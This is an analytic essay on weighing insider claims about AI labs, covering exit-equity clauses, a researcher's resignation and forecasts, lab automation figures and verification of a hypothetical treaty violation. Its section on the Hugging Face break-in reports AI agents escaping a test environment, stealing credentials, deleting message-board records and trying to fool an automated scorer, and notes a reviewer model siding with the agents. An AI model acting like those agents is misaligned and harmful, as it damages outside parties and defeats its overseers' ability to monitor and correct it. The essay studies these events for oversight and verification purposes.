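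Former employees were ideally placed to make this claim because OpenAI had given them the papers. Some may have wanted to make the company look bad, but that hardly mattered once Piper obtained the papers herself. One letter gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release or lose vested equity.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then confirmed the main point, that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity, but said that OpenAI had never used it and that he had not known about it. Within days Vox published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI similar powers and bore Altman's signature. The signature shows that he had the chance to know about the powers, but not that he did, since executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them. The documents also neither confirm nor refute his statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity.

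OpenAI told most former employees that it was releasing them from the promise. Because of the secrecy clause, their earlier silence was poor evidence that they had no complaints.

### What Jacob Coxon saw and what he predicted

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, rather than fake.

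Coxon could speak first-hand about some of this. In an interview with Axios, reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said that models recognising when someone is testing them was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Other researchers can check this with their own tests. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This statement is believable because it weakened his own case, but it covers only four months and what a pretraining researcher could see of the company. Mills mentions no specific lapse that Coxon witnessed at OpenAI either, though Coxon had spent most of the three years there.

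His claim about his colleagues is harder to check. In posts quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". He had heard this himself but did not name the speakers.

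Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), soon supported part of the claim. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger knows his own beliefs firsthand and is very well placed to describe the state of Anthropic's alignment research. He did not confirm that executives say different things to the press and to their colleagues.

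The event that both men fear has not happened, so neither could have witnessed it. A researcher at an AI company learns a good deal about what current models can do and how fast they are improving, so his forecast may be better informed than an outsider's, but it is still a forecast. Hubinger's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two men worked for the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments. Their predictions also differ somewhat. Coxon's period ends in about four years and Hubinger's in ten, and someone who puts the chance at a little over 10% thinks that humanity will probably survive.

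Coxon's warning that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners" was also an inference about how competition will affect them. His own observations at Anthropic did not confirm it, though later events could.

### What the lost equity shows

Coxon told Axios that Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests, and that he had left two months too early. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* repeated this from the interview, so the two articles count as one source. Anthropic could check his claim against his contract.

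If it is true, it is a good answer to sceptics, who sometimes dismiss warnings of extinction as advertising because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and someone who wanted to profit that way would probably have waited two more months. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too, which if anything put that equity at risk.

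A sacrifice is also stronger evidence of sincerity when it is large relative to what the person has. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement, said he had expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. He eventually kept the equity, but his refusal was still strong evidence of sincerity because he expected the loss at the time. Mills does not put a value on what Coxon gave up, so Coxon's case is harder to judge.

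A reliable witness must be sincere and also know the truth. The table uses invented figures to apply Bovens and Hartmann's model to a sacrifice that raises the chance that a witness is honest from 75% to 100%. It assumes that an unreliable witness would have an 80% chance of making either claim.

| Type of claim | Chance that he is in a position to know | Likelihood ratio if 75% likely to be honest | Likelihood ratio if certainly honest |
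|---|---|---|---|
| Something he could have witnessed | 80% | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| A forecast about the next decade | 20% | 1.2 | 1.3 |

If we were certain that the insider was honest, we would give twice as much weight to what he witnessed but hardly any more to his forecast, because people give up money for mistaken beliefs as well as correct ones.

Researchers who resign over safety also tend to be more pessimistic than their colleagues, since someone who thinks the danger is small has no reason to quit over it. Those who stay are biased too, because their equity gives them a reason to find the work acceptable. Hubinger's reply is useful partly because he stayed and was still worried.

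### Who broke into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems, but it did not yet know who. Four days later OpenAI found evidence that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet.

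The attribution of the break-in to OpenAI is the best-supported part of the case. In its August technical report, OpenAI says it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and that its own investigation had found an OpenAI server name and the same storage account. According to a passage quoted by a reader under Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had run its forensic analysis on its own infrastructure. The evidence therefore came from both companies' records, and OpenAI had no reason to claim a break-in it had not caused.

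Three accounts of the agents' behaviour followed. Hugging Face published a reconstruction in July, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published its report, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a joint one, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

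| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | About 17,600 actions, recovered from logs in an online workspace the agents had used | Its own systems and the agents' activity on them | Over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning |
| Terms | Its own investigation | Its own investigation, with advisers it had engaged | Seven agreed questions and dates chosen by OpenAI, which could remove non-public information |
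| What the agents wanted | To steal the test solutions | To solve the tests, using material they thought Hugging Face might hold | To learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it |

The accounts differ most on motive because Hugging Face could see what the intruders did but had to infer their purpose, while Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning. They found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct answer to any task, so stealing answers would have gained them little. The agents were concerned that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not running any such check.

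Their explanation is better supported than Hugging Face's, but they could not read 1,300 very long transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule that out.

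### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI gave the three investigators six days at its premises over three visits. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators objected that the set was incomplete. OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. It selected these with a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board.

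They tested this larger collection by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This check was useful because, if the company had held back important transcripts, the collection would have lacked the agents that wrote some of the messages. It could not detect messages that the agents had deleted. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, the agents had enough control over the system to delete messages.

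OpenAI also restricted what the investigators could publish. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained. The investigators said the text notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

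METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Even so, they saw much more than the CIA did in Curveball's case, where the BND refused to hand over the transcripts of his interviews.

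They could not check what OpenAI had known before the attack. OpenAI reported that one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that the test need not be stopped. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal software store, but the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reasonably presented these as missed warnings.

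These admissions are probably true because they embarrassed OpenAI, but they may not be complete. The agreement with METR and Redwood excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Readers must rely on OpenAI and advisers it engaged for the claim that it found the important warnings.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly filled this gap by reporting that OpenAI had told the agents to attack each target only through a specified weakness and had warned them that other methods would fail. The agents are therefore unlikely to have been simply doing what OpenAI asked.

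### What "leads" means in Anthropic's 26%

Hugging Face had its own records because the agents had attacked it. When research stays inside a company, there is no outside victim with records. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. This is a fair point about the tests, but outsiders must then rely on the companies' definitions.

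In September 2026, Anthropic said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

Anthropic had already reported a much higher figure for a different measure, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Both figures can be right. Suppose a researcher chooses a question, Claude writes and runs nearly all the code, and the researcher reads the results and decides what to try next. An engineer who counts code and a manager who looks at who made the decisions could honestly disagree about whether the project was automated or human research.

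Neither description shows how much faster the whole project went. If writing code used to take half of the project's time and Claude writes it ten times as fast, the project takes 55% as long, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had run into this limit because people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

The 26% also depends on the unit of measurement. If Claude leads many small experiments while people lead a few large ones, its share of projects will be higher than its share of the effort. Its share could rise even if it replaced nobody, because cheap AI labour makes more experiments worth running.

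Using Claude models as raters adds another uncertainty. GPT-5.6 Sol's sympathy for the agents it reviewed is a reason to check whether Claude models rate Claude too generously, though the models come from different companies and had different tasks. A constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than the rise from February, provided the same model rated both months in the same way. Anthropic's interests do not clearly favour a high or a low figure, because a high one may impress investors but alarm regulators.

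Asking the staff instead would not necessarily settle the question. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks. Anthropic had surveyed employees about their use of its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size, the wording, and the difficulty of giving well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not assess the September figure, but it gives reason to doubt that employees can accurately judge how much AI contributes to their own work.

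None of the insiders in these cases alleged that a company was automating its research in secret. Coxon accused the companies of racing towards self-improving AI, but Anthropic was discussing that prospect openly. If an employee does make such an allegation, investigators should first find out how he measures automation. An employee who measures it by how much code AI writes could sincerely accuse a company of hiding automation, even if the company had honestly reported whether people or AI led its projects.

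## Weighing a claim that AI research is being automated in secret

Suppose an engineer says that the AI laboratory she works for is running research agents on undeclared chips. These AI programs propose improvements to a model, write the code and run experiments to test it. The laboratory's government has signed an agreement limiting such work, and the engineer takes her claim to the international body that verifies compliance.

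No such agreement exists, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under their draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, provides. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, even if the research needs few chips.

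The engineer says that her laboratory keeps 64 undeclared H100s in a leased building. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to complete a training run of the size they want to ban, so 64 would take about six months.

### What the engineer saw

Her claim combines several statements, and she has better grounds for some than for others.

| Statement | Her basis for it | Records that should exist |
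|---|---|---|
| The building holds 64 H100s | She counted eight servers with eight chips each while repairing a network fault on 3 March | The supplier's sales and delivery records, chip serial numbers, electricity bills |
| The laboratory has not declared them | A colleague told her | The chip inventory the laboratory gave the verifying body |
| AI agents run experiments on them | She saw hundreds of jobs on a screen under an agent's account | Job logs, records of which model the agents used |
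| Nobody directs the agents | New jobs started all night | Experiment plans, code reviews, staff messages |
| The laboratory uses the results in its declared models | She recognised a training method in a later code change | Code history, training code submitted to inspectors |

The defector saw the servers and the screen herself, but she inferred her most serious allegation, that nobody directs the agents. A researcher could have queued the night's jobs before going home. The verifying body should start with the inventory of declared chips, which it can check without telling anyone. If the laboratory declared the 64 chips under a subsidiary's name, she could be wrong about the violation even if she described the room accurately.

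Job logs and code history would reveal the most about automation, but the laboratory keeps them. Its supplier, landlord and electricity company know much less, but they have no obvious reason to protect it. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so eight such servers would stand out on the electricity bill for a building leased as storage, although the bill wouldn't show what was using the power.

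*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, and inspectors verify it, for example by rerunning some of the jobs. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip time is too little for a violation. This could settle a dispute about secret jobs on declared chips, but it would not help with this engineer's claim, because inspectors cannot account for chips they do not know about.

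Her last statement may be easier to test. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that a laboratory with a small secret cluster would want to use its discoveries on its large, monitored machines. He suggests that inspectors review the training code on those machines for new methods. A new method with no declared experiments behind it would support the engineer's claim without relying on her word, although the laboratory might have taken the method from a published paper. Scher also suggests a cryptographically signed ledger of a laboratory's code, which would make it harder to rewrite that code's history.

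### Forged and generated files

The engineer brings copied job logs and screenshots of messages. Technical detail helped Curveball convince specialists, but a language model can now generate thousands of consistent log entries with plausible times, file names and errors. It would also help a forger avoid mistakes like those that exposed the Niger uranium documents as fakes. Investigators should therefore treat detail and consistency as weak evidence that a file is authentic.

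They need evidence of which machine produced the file, who has held it since and whether anyone has changed it. The original storage device is better evidence than a screenshot. A valid digital signature shows that someone with a particular key signed that exact file, but the signer may have stolen the key, and the contents may be false. The engineer could also have given a lawyer a hash of the file in March. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If the file still produced the same code in October, she could have made it up by March but not after a quarrel with her manager in June.

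A match with records she had no way of seeing would be much stronger evidence. Suppose her logs list chip serial numbers, and the manufacturer's files show that it sold those chips to a company at the laboratory's address. She could hardly have guessed the serial numbers, though a rival state that had hacked the manufacturer could have given them to her.

The laboratory can forge files too, so investigators should apply the same tests to any logs it produces in its defence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that forging financial documents is harder when employees can safely report it. The laboratory's agents may also have altered the logs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained enough control of their message board to delete messages. A gap in the logs therefore would not by itself show that managers had hidden anything.

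### What a failed search can show

The failure to find weapons in Iraq eventually became strong evidence that there were none. A failure to find a secret AI project may be weaker evidence, because such a project may need far less space than an arsenal and so be easier to hide.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates, from the original papers, how much computing power each took to develop. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Scher cites this estimate and calls that many chips "effectively undetectable", because he knows of no method that would reliably find every such cluster. Eight H100s fit in one server and use about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. The draft agreement would let anyone keep twice that many unmonitored,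 so finding eight would not prove a violation unless inspectors could also show what the chips were being used for.

Barnett's figure does not mean that eight chips are enough to compete with the leading laboratories. He counted only experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. The computing capacity behind new innovations was also roughly doubling each year, and if that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. But researchers short of chips would probably have used them more efficiently. Barnett and Scher both work at MIRI, and the estimate supports the institute's argument that limiting chips is not enough without also limiting research. Barnett published the full list of innovations, so others can check his estimates.

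Large clusters are harder to hide, though experts differ on how much harder. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably relatively easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is more cautious, concluding that a facility with even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide but can't be fully ruled out. According to the same paper, public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them, and further tracing might leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips would fill more than 15,000 rooms like the one the engineer described.

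A failed search is stronger evidence against a secret cluster if the search was likely to find one. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% probability that the cluster exists. If their search had a 90% chance of finding an existing cluster, finding nothing lowers that probability to 9%. If it had only a 10% chance, the probability falls to 47%. A prompt search of the building the engineer named is closer to the first case, and a survey of the whole country's electricity use is closer to the second. Investigators should write down their estimate of the search's chance of success before they begin, so that they cannot decide afterwards that finding nothing shows how well the laboratory hides things.

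A small project also has fewer potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 at OpenAI and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts exclude most of the builders, suppliers and maintenance staff who might also notice a violation. Elaborate concealment can add witnesses. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, though only in demanding conditions. Baker and colleagues point out that the state might have to hire one of the few companies that have built such centres, whose employees could report the project.

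Once AI agents do most of the engineering, only a handful of people may know about a project. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. He may be right, but automation will leave fewer colleagues who can confirm a whistleblower's account. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A laboratory could remove that training, but the people who removed it would become potential witnesses.

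### Her motives and her handlers

The engineer may want a reward, own shares in a competitor, resent a manager or fear what the agents could become, and each motive would distort her account differently. If she wants a reward, she has a reason to exaggerate the number of chips, so investigators should count them or find the delivery records. A grievance is more likely to affect whom she blames than how many servers she reports. If she owns shares in a competitor, she might time her report to disrupt a product launch, but the timing would reveal little about whether the chips exist. If she is frightened, she may be sincere and still mistake an agent that restarts failed jobs for one that runs the whole project.

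*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least 87% appeared to have moral reasons, while money played a part in 27% of the cases. But the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot show how often someone with moral motives makes a false accusation. Between 20% and 33% had taken part in the wrongdoing they reported. If our engineer installed the servers herself, she would know more about them, but she would also have a reason to blame others, as Hussein Kamel did.

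Several people or groups may have influenced her account before the verifying body hears it. A lawyer may leave out her doubts and describe what she saw in terms that fit a reward scheme. A journalist might find a second witness, but publishing the laboratory's address would give it time to empty the building and let later sources repeat the published details. A campaign group that wants AI development stopped can introduce only the insiders with alarming stories. A rival state might invent or embellish a claim to slow the laboratory down or to get its own inspectors inside.

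The verifying body has interests too. It may want a discovery that justifies its budget, or it may not want to anger a government whose cooperation it needs. Its interviewers should ask the engineer for the names of anyone who has already questioned her, record her account in her own words before showing her any documents, and keep that record alongside every later version.

### Asylum, rewards and protected channels

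Insiders take a large personal risk for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. In Beri and Baker's sample, 57 to 67% suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. An engineer in a state's secret program could face prison, and so could her family. The case for helping such people is strong, and several of the proposals would help them.

The draft agreement would require states to prohibit retaliation, offer anonymous reporting channels, and give whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage. It would also void contracts that forbid employees to report violations. The asylum provision has American precedents. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Beri and Baker propose S visas, which the United States gives to foreign informants.

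Beri and Baker also favour paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty, perhaps 10 to 30%, as the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. Scher reports that the SEC's program has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a secret government project may never pay a fine for whistleblowers to share. Scher and colleagues mention payment only as an option, because a government might see it as bribing its citizens to defect.

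These incentives could also encourage insiders to invent violations, as Curveball invented his trucks to get asylum. The draft would protect people who give "credible information" about violations in good faith. An engineer who truthfully said that her laboratory had declared every chip would not qualify, so an insider who wanted to leave the country would have a reason to allege a violation. The draft also does not define "credible", and American analysts had called Curveball credible.

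Baker and colleagues recognise that rewards could prompt false allegations, and suggest paying only when investigators can confirm a claim independently. This is a sensible rule for payment, but it would not deter everyone, since a liar who faces no penalty for a false report loses little by trying. It would also sometimes leave an honest engineer unpaid because her laboratory had hidden the chips well.

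The rule would work badly for asylum. Someone in danger cannot wait a year for confirmation, and a government may punish her for talking to inspectors whether or not her claim is true. Officials who play no part in the investigation should decide whether to grant her asylum, based on whether she worked where she says and what would happen to her if she went home. As far as possible, they should not know whether she accused the laboratory or cleared it, so that she cannot improve her chances by exaggerating. They cannot ignore her testimony completely, because it is part of the reason she is in danger. This approach would also attract people who only want to emigrate, so governments would probably limit the number of places.

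The most promising design does not rely on employees volunteering to come forward. Baker and colleagues suggest that a laboratory periodically send relevant employees to a building that the verifying body controls. Every visit would last the same time, so the laboratory could not tell who had reported something. Interviewers could ask employees to check the laboratory's declarations about their work, or to give information that should match those declarations.

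These visits would produce accounts from people who had nothing to gain by alleging a violation, including many who had seen nothing wrong. Exile groups rarely passed on such accounts. A laboratory could still confine a violation to a few loyal people, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. Their proposals are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips, so the visits might miss a room with 64 chips.

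### Screening 200 reports

Suppose the verifying body receives 200 reports in a year, 10 of them true, and its check passes 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones. These figures are invented.

| Stage | True reports left | False reports left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| After one check | 9 | 19 | 32% |
| After a second, independent check | About 8 | About 2 | About 80% |

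Even with a check that is right nine times out of ten, two thirds of the reports that pass are false, because so many were false to begin with. The second check makes the remaining reports much more reliable, but it also rejects another true one.

The second check helps this much only if its errors differ from those of the first. If the first check is for deliveries of servers and the second is for high electricity use, a building full of ordinary computers that render films would pass both. If half of the false reports that survived the first check also passed the second, about 8 true reports and 9 or 10 false ones would remain.

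The same arithmetic applies to rewards. Suppose a generous scheme doubles the true reports to 20 but raises the false ones to 780. After two independent checks, about 16 true and 8 false reports remain. The scheme finds twice as many violations, but it also leaves about four times as many false accusations standing and requires 800 first checks instead of 200. Beri and Baker rightly say that a whistleblower office needs enough staff to sift its tips. Without them, a reward could cause the engineer's report to be overlooked among hundreds of others.

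### From a private query to a public accusation

How much evidence investigators need depends on how they plan to act on the claim. Asking about it privately does little harm if it turns out to be false, but a false public accusation could ruin a company or start a crisis between states.

| Evidence | Reasonable action |
|---|---|
| The engineer's account alone | Protect her, record what she says, and check the inventory and other records already on file |
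| Proof that she had access, and no declaration that covers the chips | Ask the laboratory's government privately about all its leased buildings |
| An outside record that conflicts with the declarations, such as a delivery of chips | Interview more staff, examine job logs and rerun some declared jobs |
| Two independent records, or one that the laboratory cannot explain | Inspect the building at short notice |
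| The chips themselves, with logs or code from a verified origin that show prohibited work | Accuse the laboratory publicly and consider penalties |

Baker and colleagues propose a similar progression, from requests for clarification to focused investigation and then more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, they would let the verifying body demand that a state switch off some or all of its AI clusters while inspectors investigate. This would be expensive, and it would not stop work on undeclared chips.

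Under the draft agreement, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge a private query and five days to answer it, which is long enough to move eight servers. Investigators should therefore ask the supplier and the electricity company for their records before sending the query. Asking about every leased building also makes it harder for the laboratory to work out who talked.

An inspection does not require near-certainty, because its purpose is to find out whether a report is true. But the draft allows at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. Without that limit, it could be reasonable to inspect after one check in the screening example, when about a third of the remaining reports are true. The host government would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could watch the site and search vehicles until then.

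A more serious obstacle is that the draft requires an executive council to approve inspections by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could presumably block an inspection of its own laboratory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled their inspections, a state cannot refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher notes that no state has ever requested one.

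Even after two good checks, about one in five reports in the example is still false. That is far too many for a public accusation, let alone for the "Protective Actions" that the draft permits on "credible evidence", which include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft calls these actions a last resort and would normally require sanctions or other measures first, but it describes the evidence needed for them in almost the same terms as the information needed for an inspection. A government that wanted to bomb a data centre could claim that an engineer's plausible story met the standard. An agreement of this kind should require physical evidence or records from several independent holders before anyone uses force, and it should name the people who judge whether the evidence is good enough.

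If inspectors find the room empty, they should report that they did not confirm the engineer's claim and say how likely they were to find the chips if she was right. If they later learn that she made the story up, they should retract her report and notify everyone who received it, including any government that has already acted on it.
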